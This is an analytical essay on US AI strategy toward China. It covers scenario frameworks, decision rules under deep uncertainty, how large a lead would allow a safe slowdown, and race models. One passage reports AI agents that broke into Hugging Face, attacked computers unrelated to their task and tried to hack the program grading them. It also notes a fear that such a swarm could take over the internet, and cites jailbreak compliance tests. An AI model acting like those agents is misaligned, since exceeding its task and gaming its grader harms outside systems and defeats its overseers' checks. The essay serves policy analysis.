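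In World 3, China is also racing towards superintelligence, but anyone can copy a breakthrough quickly. The first country to succeed would have only a short lead, so Sullivan and Feldman would put much more effort into protecting computer networks, infrastructure and public health. They would still pay for advanced research, because the United States would be exposed for a while if a rival got there first. Washington and Beijing might find it easier to cooperate than in World 1, since both would fear what terrorists or rogue states could do with the technology.

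World 8 resembles the competition over 5G mobile networks. American companies lead, others copy them, and the winner is whoever gets its systems into the most factories and foreign networks. Private investors would have less reason to fund the largest models, and the government less reason to intervene.

The same policy can be essential in one world and harmful in another. In World 1, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten chip export controls as far as officials could enforce them. In World 3, the controls would be nearly useless if copying was easy because China had good chips of its own, but they could still delay China if it was relying on theft or distillation. In World 7, the controls might even make it harder to sell American systems abroad. Supporters and opponents of export controls may therefore disagree more about which world to expect than about chips.

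Some priorities hold across most of the worlds: computing power and the electricity to run it, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research, skilled people, risk management, the spread of American AI abroad, and allies. The list is sensible but so broad that it is little help in dividing a budget, and nearly any administration could claim to be following it.

Sullivan and Feldman also describe how to choose a strategy. Officials would first pick a base case, the world they think most likely, and test each policy against it. They would then consider the worlds where the United States would be in most danger, even if those are improbable. They would ask which policies work in several worlds, which they could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case proved wrong. Intelligence agencies would watch for changes on each of the three questions and revise the odds of each world.

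### Choosing when nobody agrees on the odds

Officials planning for AI don't know the odds of different outcomes, as a casino does at roulette. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls a situation deeply uncertain when the people deciding do not know, or cannot agree on, how likely future events are or which model best connects actions to consequences. Jason Matheny of RAND described such decisions to Schneider and Hauser as the other side of forecasting.

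Several rules exist for such decisions, and they can lead to different choices. Suppose a government can sprint to build the most advanced models, spread existing AI through the economy and the armed forces, or do some of each. The table below shows invented payoffs, with higher numbers being better. For brevity, it covers only two futures, one in which superintelligence comes and is hard to copy, and one in which progress is bounded.

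| Strategy | Superintelligence, hard to copy | Bounded progress | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 10 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Spread existing AI | 0 | 8 | 0 | 10 |
| Mixed | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The expected value of a strategy is its average payoff, weighted by the probability of each future. If p is the probability of superintelligence that is hard to copy, the three expected values are:

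> Sprint: 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p
>
> Spread: 0p + 8(1 − p) = 8 − 8p
>
> Mixed: 6p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + p

Spreading existing AI is best when p is below one-third, and sprinting is best when p is above three-sevenths, or about 43 percent. The mixed strategy is best only in the narrow range between them, so an official who trusts her probabilities will usually choose either spreading or sprinting.

A rule called maximin ignores probabilities and selects the strategy with the best worst result. Here that is the mixed strategy, whose result is never below 5. The rule is so cautious that it would select the mixed strategy even if the chance of superintelligence were one in a thousand, when spreading existing AI would be worth almost 8 on average.

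Minimax regret compares each strategy's score with the best score available in the future that occurs. If progress is bounded, a government that sprinted gets 2 when it could have had 8, so its regret is 6, but if superintelligence comes, its regret is zero. The mixed strategy again does best by this rule, because its largest regret is 4. An official who plans for superintelligence alone will sprint, since 10 is the highest number in that column.

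The mixed strategy is also a natural compromise between people who disagree about when superintelligence will come. Suppose one official puts p at 20 percent and another puts it at 60. The first wants to spread existing AI, which she values at 6.4, and the second wants to sprint, which he values at 6.8. She values the mixed strategy at 5.2 and he values it at 5.6, so each would lose 1.2 points by accepting it. She would lose 2.8 points by accepting his strategy, and he would lose 3.6 by accepting hers.

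### Robust decision making

RAND researchers have turned this idea into a method. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina, sceptics at RAND challenged the builders of its detailed combat simulations to predict the war. The builders declined, saying the simulations were meant to give insight. The sceptics questioned the value of insight from a model whose predictions nobody trusted. In the early 1990s, Lempert and Popper began to develop one answer at RAND, which was to use models to find out when a plan would fail.

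Robust decision making starts with a plan, whereas the usual approach is to predict the future and then choose the best plan for it. The planners agree on their goals, their options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then run a computer model hundreds or thousands of times with different assumptions and look for the conditions that separate the runs where the plan succeeds from those where it fails. The planners change the plan to deal with the conditions that make it fail, and the analysts test it again.

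Lempert and colleagues describe how this worked for a water agency in Southern California. In 2005 the agency planned to use 75 percent more groundwater and 600 percent more recycled water, but it had not considered climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and it failed in about 120 of them. RAND counted the plan as failing if the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the agency's best estimate.

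Statistical analysis showed that three conditions had to occur together to cause high costs: at least 10 percent less rain, less of the rain soaking into the ground, and a larger than expected effect of climate on imported water. RAND then tested the same plan with an added rule that the agency would compare its projected supply with demand every five years and act if the gap passed a set limit. Failures fell to about 30. The agency eventually chose a flexible plan with some extra recycling and water storage, which failed in 25 cases. Even customers who doubted climate change could support it, because it did not require them to believe any particular forecast.

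The count of 120 failures for the first plan depends on which assumptions RAND chose to test, so it can't be read as a 60 percent chance that the plan would fail. The list of conditions to watch was more useful than the count.

The method can also expose an assumption that determines a study's conclusion. In 2007 Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office found that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but both assumed that a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND varied 17 assumptions and found that the guarantee saved money if Congress paid almost any realistic share of uninsured losses. A government study of AI could have the same flaw if it assumed that China was racing when it assessed every option.

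Both examples come from the method's developers, who have reason to choose good ones. They are also easier problems than AI. Hydrologists can check their models of how rain becomes groundwater against past years. RAND's *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) also used the method to plan a mix of munitions, but military planners know roughly what a missile does. Nobody has a tested model of how an AI lead turns into military power, and running a bad model a thousand times could make officials more confident without making them better informed.

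The warning signs may be the most practical part of the method for AI. Pruet and colleagues propose two simple measures that could serve as signs: how much AI output of a given quality a country can produce continuously, and how long it would take to turn its scattered computing to a national purpose in an emergency. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to set thresholds in advance for when AI that automates AI research is likely to become dangerous. If a threshold were crossed, companies would get incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the AI they already have.

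Fist and colleagues, who work at or with the Institute for Progress, a think tank, also recommend steps to take now. They require each step to be cheap or clearly useful even if automated research never becomes a serious danger. Better ways to verify what computers are being used for would meet that standard. Extending the American lead over China, another of their aims, meets it less clearly, because a larger lead is worth much less if catching up is easy.

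### What it means to assume the worst

Chorev and Predd (2025), in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, make a milder argument than their title suggests. They recall that the September 11, 2001, attacks ended President George W. Bush's plan to reduce America's commitments abroad, that the Arab revolutions pulled President Obama back into the Middle East, and that Russia's invasion of Ukraine upset President Biden's hopes for a stable relationship with Moscow. Officials could see many of the forces behind these events but had not planned for the hardest forms they might take.

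Chorev and Predd think AI could bring an even greater shock this decade, and want leaders to be ready to change their plans if it does. They write that nobody can know the course of AI with certainty, and ask officials to debate competing strategies with humility. A year later, Chorev said in RAND's *AI, China, and the New Risks to U.S. Security* (2026) that nearly every American security strategy since the Cold War had needed rethinking after events, some of which were foreseeable.

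Taken literally, "assume the worst" can lead to different strategies. In the invented table, an official who compares the worst result of each strategy chooses the mixed one. An official who decides that superintelligence is the worst future and plans only for that chooses to sprint, and scores 2 if progress turns out to be bounded.

Policymakers also have more than one disaster to plan for. Jim Mitre of RAND pointed out in *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025) that a new Manhattan Project makes sense if the only fear is losing the lead, but it might drive China to race. He said a moratorium makes sense if the only fear is an AI that escapes human control, but it might let China get ahead. He advised against optimising for any single problem. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) try to follow that advice in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting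 Stability*. They would make America's AI industry harder to disrupt and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, whatever course the technology takes. Their strategy is not meant to win the race or to slow it.

Preparing for extreme outcomes can also draw money and attention away from ordinary ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that claims of imminent superintelligence were speculative and could divert resources from more certain problems. AI has advanced greatly since then, but the point about resources still holds. CNAS (2025) replied in effect that officials should guard against the worst outcomes even if they don't know whether AGI is possible. The two positions conflict less when a precaution costs little, because even a small chance of disaster can then justify it. A national sprint costs far more and may create new dangers, so it needs much stronger evidence.

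A precaution must also work, and people with opposite views of AI recommend much the same test. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of apocalyptic claims and urges readers to examine the steps by which a catastrophe would happen. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, a detailed forecast of very rapid progress, is far more alarmed. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* advises anyone proposing a policy to write a plausible story in which the policy improves the world, and reports that many proposals fail this test.

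### The cost of waiting

Officials may respond to this uncertainty by doing nothing, which is also a strategy. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior security figures, including the former national security adviser H. R. McMaster and the former Pentagon policy chief Colin Kahl. They conclude that uncertainty may have produced a "false stability". Governments keep their old plans because expensive changes seem premature while scientists disagree about whether AI will upset existing defences. Those plans may stop working before the scientists agree.

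They add that much of the debate over when far more capable AI will arrive is now between two years and ten. For a military planner the difference is small, since both are short compared with the time institutions take to change. Several interviewees also thought that AI already on sale could reshape international security. OpenAI has an interest in this conclusion, because its proposed remedy gives AI companies a larger role in advising governments. But the comparison of timescales does not depend on OpenAI's word, and even an official who expects ten years has to start some changes now.

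More reports may not be enough to make officials act. One interviewee said the problem was a lack of "visceral belief", not of information. Exercises may help build that belief. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND's "Day After" exercises, in which participants respond to an AI crisis, led by someone playing the national security adviser. Each crisis is also a sign of where AI might be heading, so participants practise recognising a change of direction as well as dealing with an emergency.

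### Problems with the eight worlds

Yes-or-no questions leave out the cases in between, and AI may well become one of them. Pruet and colleagues describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in a few areas, such as hacking, and ordinary ones elsewhere. Sullivan and Feldman would class it as bounded. They say a narrow lead could be decisive if AI reaches superintelligence, but a few months' lead in hacking alone could also matter a great deal in a war.

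It is also hard to classify catching up as easy or difficult. Chinese models trail American ones by only months on most tests, which suggests that copying is fairly easy, yet China remains very short of advanced chips. The evidence on China's intent also points more to mixed aims than to either racing or not racing. Sullivan and Feldman accept that there are middle cases and suggest treating each question as a matter of probability. That helps, but a 50 percent chance that China is racing is different from certainty that its aims are mixed, and the two may call for different policies.

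The three questions also affect one another. Suppose an official sees a 40 percent chance of superintelligence, a 50 percent chance that it would be hard to copy, and a 30 percent chance that China races. Multiplying these gives World 1 a probability of 6 percent. But China would have more reason to race if superintelligence looked close and hard to copy. If that raised its chance of racing to 60 percent, the probability of World 1 would double to 12 percent. Sullivan and Feldman recognise this connection and expect China to start racing almost overnight if America reached superintelligence alone. World 2 might therefore not last long enough to need its own strategy.

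American policy can also change the odds. In the invented table, an official who puts p at 30 percent should spread existing AI, which is worth 5.6 to her, rather than sprint, which is worth 4.4. But if a sprint would itself raise the chance of superintelligence to 50 percent, its value rises to 6 and she should sprint, partly because sprinting makes the future that favors it more likely.

Whether that is a good reason depends on the 10 in the table, and choosing such numbers is political. If a sprint might end in war or in an AI that nobody can control, an official could reasonably cut its payoff from 10 to 5. The mixed strategy would then be better in both futures, so no probability of superintelligence could justify a sprint. Sullivan and Feldman define success as security, broad prosperity and democratic values, along with continued American advantages over China, so a planner in Beijing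 or Delhi would fill in the table differently.

Even Americans who accept that definition may disagree about the numbers. Sebastian Mallaby argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that staying ahead of China, calming an anxious public and sustaining innovation conflict with one another. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that once superintelligence is clearly within reach, a question should be added about whether it would be beneficial or dangerous. Officials need at least a rough answer sooner, because the answer determines whether they should try to reach superintelligence first.

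The choice of questions matters as much as the payoffs. Lempert and colleagues warn that a small set of scenarios can look arbitrary or biased. RAND's own eight futures differ in how centralised AGI development is, which Sullivan and Feldman treat as a choice within one of their worlds. Three more yes-or-no questions would turn eight worlds into 64, far too many to have a ready-made plan for each, as Sullivan and Feldman want. Their framework is probably most useful for another purpose they recommend, getting people to say which future they are assuming before they argue about policy.

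A government with a plan for every world may also fail to commit to any of them. The mixed strategy did well in the table because half a sprint had more than half the value of a full sprint. Large projects often don't work that way, since half the chips needed for a training run may produce nothing useful. If the mixed strategy scored 4 in each future instead of 6 and 5, it would still be the maximin choice, but it would not have the highest expected value at any odds.

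Sullivan and Feldman recommend following the base case and hedging against the others, which at least forces officials to say what they expect. It also helps to separate reversible choices from irreversible ones. Matheny gives the example of publishing a model's code, which its developer cannot take back after discovering a danger. A government can more safely postpone a decision like that than the construction of power stations, which take years to build and would be useful in nearly all eight worlds.

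A plan that changes course can beat any fixed one if the signs come early enough. Suppose a government starts with the mixed strategy, learns halfway through which future it is in, and gets half its payoff from each stage. Its total payoff would be 8 if superintelligence comes and 6.5 if progress is bounded. At a 40 percent chance of superintelligence, its expected payoff would be 7.1, compared with 5.4 for the best fixed strategy. But if superintelligence is hard to copy, a sprint that starts halfway may be too late to gain anything. The government would then get only the 3 points from the first stage if superintelligence comes, and the plan's expected payoff would fall to 5.1, less than that of staying with the mixed strategy throughout.

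## How large a lead would make it safe to slow down

A government that thinks AI is becoming dangerous may want its companies to slow down but fear that a rival will overtake them. How long they can safely slow down depends on how far ahead they are, which nobody knows exactly.

This problem became a public dispute in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face had acted as a swarm, attacking computers unrelated to their task and trying to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

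He wants companies to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. He also wants companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the pace of progress, though he does not want companies to stop training models. After that agreement, he would seek one with China. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

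But Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. He therefore wants the lead to be as large as possible. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he thinks tighter chip controls and better protection against theft could widen it over the next three to five years. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed laws that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself, and repeated that authoritarian states must not get there first.

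President Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same rivalry. He called efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake America, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

### What a pause would use up

Suppose American companies are on track to reach some dangerous level of AI ability six months before Chinese companies. They could delay by four months and still get there two months ahead, but if they delayed by a year, China would get there six months before them. With a lead of about six months, then, America would fall behind if it took the extra year or two that Amodei wants, unless China slowed down as well.

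Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026, suggests that America could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing loopholes in its chip controls and stopping distillation. That lead would be about as long as the delay Amodei proposed four months later.

Slowing down uses up a lead more gradually than stopping does. At half speed, a company loses half a month of its lead every month, so a six-month lead lasts a year. At three-quarters speed, it lasts two years. Ordinary safety rules may use up even less. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that America's computing advantage is worth one to two years, while the effect of safety rules is so small that it's unclear whether they help or hurt.

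These calculations assume the lead is known. A hypothetical estimate might instead have a median of six months and an 80 percent chance that the true lead is between three and nine months. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 2.3 months, and a four-month pause has about a 20 percent chance of using up the whole lead. The table compares this estimate with a less certain one that has the same median.

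| Length of pause | Chance of using up the lead, 80% range of 3–9 months | Same, 80% range of 1–11 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 10% | 22% |
| 4 months | 20% | 30% |
| 6 months | 50% | 50% |
| 8 months | 80% | 70% |

An official willing to accept a 10 percent risk could pause for three months with the more precise estimate but only one month with the vaguer one. Better measurement would therefore allow two more months of safety work, even if the median estimate stayed the same.

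Using up a lead isn't necessarily a disaster. A Chinese lead of a few weeks could matter little or a great deal, depending on how soon China could put the new models to military use. The table gives the chance of losing the lead, but an official still has to judge how much harm that would do.

### A rival that slows down too

The table also assumes that China keeps advancing at the same speed whatever America does. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives good reasons to doubt this. Chinese companies distil American models, copy methods American companies have already proved, and buy training data more cheaply a few months after the Americans bought it. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save energy. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would get less of this help.

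ChinaTalk bases its estimate of how much distillation helps Chinese companies partly on work by the Institute for Progress. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation shortens this lead by about six and a half months, leaving a gap close to the measured one. But the institute had little evidence on the effect of distillation and relied partly on DeepSeek's own experiments with R1.

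A four-month American pause would shorten the lead by only two months if it also halved China's rate of progress. In the invented example, the chance of losing the whole lead would then fall from 20 percent to about 4 percent.

The effect on the lead also depends on how America slows down. One option is to limit the computing its companies use. If 16 times the computing adds 13 months to the lead, each of the four doublings adds a little over three, so halving American companies' computing might shorten the lead by about three months. Another option is to let companies keep building models but make them hold new ones back for testing. ChinaTalk expects this to preserve the American lead or even widen it, because Chinese companies would have nothing new to distil in the meantime. However, it would do little about Amodei's main worry, that AI will improve itself inside the companies before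 anyone releases it.

Some of this reassurance disappears if America stops distillation. Anthropic says its new safeguards may have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the safeguards last, America's lead should grow, but China's progress would also depend less on America's, so a pause would use up the lead at closer to the full rate. An analyst should therefore not assume both that the lead will be much larger and that China will slow down whenever America does.

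China could also speed up. If its leaders saw a pause as an opportunity, they could release the Nvidia chips held in Hong Kong and direct them to the best laboratories. If Chinese companies then advanced one and a half times as fast, a four-month pause would shorten the lead by six months and have an even chance of eliminating it. Depending on how China reacts, the risk of losing the lead during the same pause could be 4 percent or 50 percent, a much wider spread than uncertainty about the current gap produces.

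### No agreed number

Zilan Qian objects to Amodei's argument on the grounds that nobody has said how large the lead must be. People in Washington told Qian that America needed stricter export controls so that it could get further ahead and feel more comfortable about slowing down. When Qian asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. The policies they favoured implied that a larger lead was always better, and on that view there is always a reason to put off slowing down.

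Qian thinks anxiety keeps moving the target, since people who fear losing the race look beyond test results for other Chinese advantages. Qian lists six. Three concern what goes into AI:

| Supposed Chinese advantage | Grounds for it | Qian's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Many science graduates, and some famous researchers returning from America | Chinese laboratories are smaller, short of chips and pay about an eighth as much |
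| Electricity | China generates about twice as much as America | Industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips |
| Data | Surveillance, and Chinese websites that foreigners can't search | Chinese companies seldom share data, and only about 1.1 percent of web content is in Chinese |

The other three beliefs are that China is better at selling AI, at getting people to use its open models, and at spreading the technology through its economy. People who hold these beliefs may accept that American models are better but see that as America's only advantage and think a slowdown would give it up.

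Qian's replies on talent, electricity and data are convincing for a pause of a few months, because none of the three could produce a better model that quickly without more chips. The beliefs about use are harder to dismiss. Anthropic itself warns that a country with slightly worse models could gain the advantage by adopting them faster. But if the danger from China comes from adoption, a larger American lead in models won't solve the problem. America could slow the development of new models while adopting existing ones faster.

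Anxiety is one reason there is no agreed number. Another is that the lead America needs depends on how long safety work will take and how much harm a Chinese lead would do, and experts disagree about both. Bauschard (2026) adds in *The Race to What?* that the argument for racing leaves open which capabilities America must lead in, by how much and for how long. Anthropic has set a goal of 12 to 24 months, but it did not promise to slow down on reaching it.

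Policymakers can't use an estimate of America's lead over China to decide whether to slow down unless they know how large a lead would be enough. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, said that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. He did not say how large the lead would have to be for a month not to matter. The article starts from a similar estimate but argues that China could not keep up without American help, which makes slowing down look safer.

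An official who wanted the estimate to affect decisions could commit to a rule beforehand. For example, companies might slow down while the lead on a named index is above six months, and return to full speed if it falls below four. The lower threshold would need a margin for delayed information, since outsiders can measure Chinese progress only when a company releases a model. Rules like this also need ways to check that companies are slowing down. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop such tools. In their letter, which Zvi reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they warn that the world does not yet have them.

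### When knowing the gap makes a race more dangerous

Better estimates of a rival help an official decide how long to pause, but they can also change how both sides behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect.

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so each team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The chance of a disaster that ruins everyone is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 0 for a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

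Suppose there are two teams, μ and e both equal 1, and neither team knows its own capability or the other's. Adding a little safety benefits a team when it wins, which happens half the time, but makes it less likely to win. The gain and the loss balance when s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent.

If both teams know both capabilities, the team that is behind may give up safety completely, because it would rather risk disaster than lose. The leader can still win if its safety level is no higher than its lead. If it is 0.1 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90 percent. Each team's capability is a random number from 0 to 1, so the average lead is one-third and the average chance of disaster is 67 percent.

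The leader in this example follows Amodei's recommendation by slowing down exactly as much as its lead allows. This is very safe when the lead is large and very dangerous when it is small. Teams that know nothing take moderate care because they can't tell how close the race is.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that more information, more teams and more enmity can all raise the danger, but the effect of information depends on what the teams already know. The table gives the chance of disaster for two teams under different assumptions. A larger μ means skill matters more to winning relative to taking risks.

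| What each team knows | μ = 1, e = 1 | μ = 1, e = 0.5 | μ = 4, e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 56% | 8% |
| Both | 67% | 42% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every column, but real companies know a good deal about their own models, so the useful comparison for them is between the last two rows. Learning the rival's capability makes no difference in the first column, lowers the danger in the second and raises it in the third. The model therefore shows that accurate information can increase the danger, but it is a poor reason to keep measurements of the gap secret, because nobody can say which column best describes the United States and China.

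The model also leaves out agreements. RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) introduces the AGI race through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two captured partners in crime must each decide whether to betray the other. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both talk. If the AI race works this way, a promise to slow down is worthless unless someone can enforce it. But if each country fears a disaster more than it wants to win, each will prefer to slow down as long as the other does too, and the problem is whether they can trust each other to do so. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) similarly suggests that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

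*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, applies a newer two-country model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to Amodei's essay. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the follower rushes to catch up, which is what Amodei fears. In the model, this ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, not when it has fewer chips. The article therefore criticises Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing reports of AI accidents with Beijing.

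Convincing Beijing that AI is dangerous might not be enough, because Chinese leaders have a reason to slow down if they fear losing control of AI, but a reason to hurry if they fear American AI. The day after Amodei's essay appeared, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published his own warning about AI. KPBS reports that he was worried "certain nations" could use it to find weaknesses in China's networks.

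### Can warnings of a race start one?

The steps a country takes to protect itself can make a rival feel less safe and respond, leaving both worse off. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. In AI, an American who believes China is racing may call for tighter controls and faster development. Chinese officials may then decide they have to race, which would make the original belief true.

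There is some evidence of this among Chinese researchers. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang 2026) describes a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, published in September. Liu expects AI to match his own skills within a year and regrets it, but says he has no choice but to join the "cruel arms race" because other companies would go ahead without him. He adds that letting Anthropic control the most advanced AI would be as serious as letting Hitler get the atomic bomb first, which was the fear that drove the Manhattan Project's physicists.

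Online comments on the post were overwhelmingly supportive, and state-owned media covered it sympathetically. Zhang argues that Chinese engineers used to think they shared ideals and business sense with their American counterparts, and are now discovering that some Americans see themselves as fighting a new Cold War. But Liu does not make Chinese policy, and he was also thinking about competition between companies, which would exist without any rivalry between governments.

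American officials can react in a similar way. In a RAND exercise that Predd and colleagues describe, participants had to respond to a Chinese crash programme to build AGI. They discussed needing to check the claims behind China's timetable, and often recommended more investment and looser energy rules. The scenario began with the programme already under way, so it can't show whether participants would have believed such a programme existed on weaker evidence.

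The self-fulfilling story explains less well how the competition began. China published its AI plan in 2017, and Anthropic points out that its main chip-industry programmes started years before the American controls. American alarm did not create Chinese leaders' ambition to lead, though it may since have made them more determined to do without American chips.

### What ignoring a real rival would cost

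Anthropic cites its own model, Mythos Preview, as one reason to stay ahead. It argues that if a Chinese rival had built the model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, also argues that a close race makes both sides less careful and that Chinese companies are already less careful than American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In tests by CAISI, a US government body, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for American models. An American pause for safety could make the world less safe if it let Chinese companies take the lead with such models.

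Armstrong's model supports Anthropic's point about close races, but it also shows that widening the lead can increase the risk of disaster. When both teams know where they stand, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the safety level is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 percent. If chip controls raise the lead to 0.4 but also raise enmity to 0.8, the safety level falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent. If enmity rises only to 0.6, the chance of disaster falls to 33 percent. The case for widening the lead therefore depends on how much hostility that creates, which analysts have hardly tried to measure.

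The Soviet biological weapons programme supports both sides of the argument. The Soviets did not follow the Americans in showing restraint, but one reason seems to have been their mistaken belief that the Americans were cheating. If inspectors could have shown them that the Americans were not, the Soviets would have had at least one less reason to build the weapons.

On balance, ignoring China would be the larger mistake, because its companies are only months behind and would stay that close for a while even if American officials stopped talking about a race. That doesn't justify every measure taken in the name of staying ahead. Protecting model weights from theft preserves the lead without taking away anything China is entitled to. Chip controls are more provocative, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that Beijing will ask what cooperation on safety means while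 America restricts its access to computing.

In September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a modest first step that Amodei welcomed while insisting on export controls. According to Kumari, he thinks larger agreements must either have strong verification or cover matters where cheating would not bring a decisive military advantage. A shared rule to test models for acute dangers might qualify. A limit on how fast AI improves itself would be much harder to check because, as The New Indian Express puts it, a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks exactly like one "answering questions about recipes".
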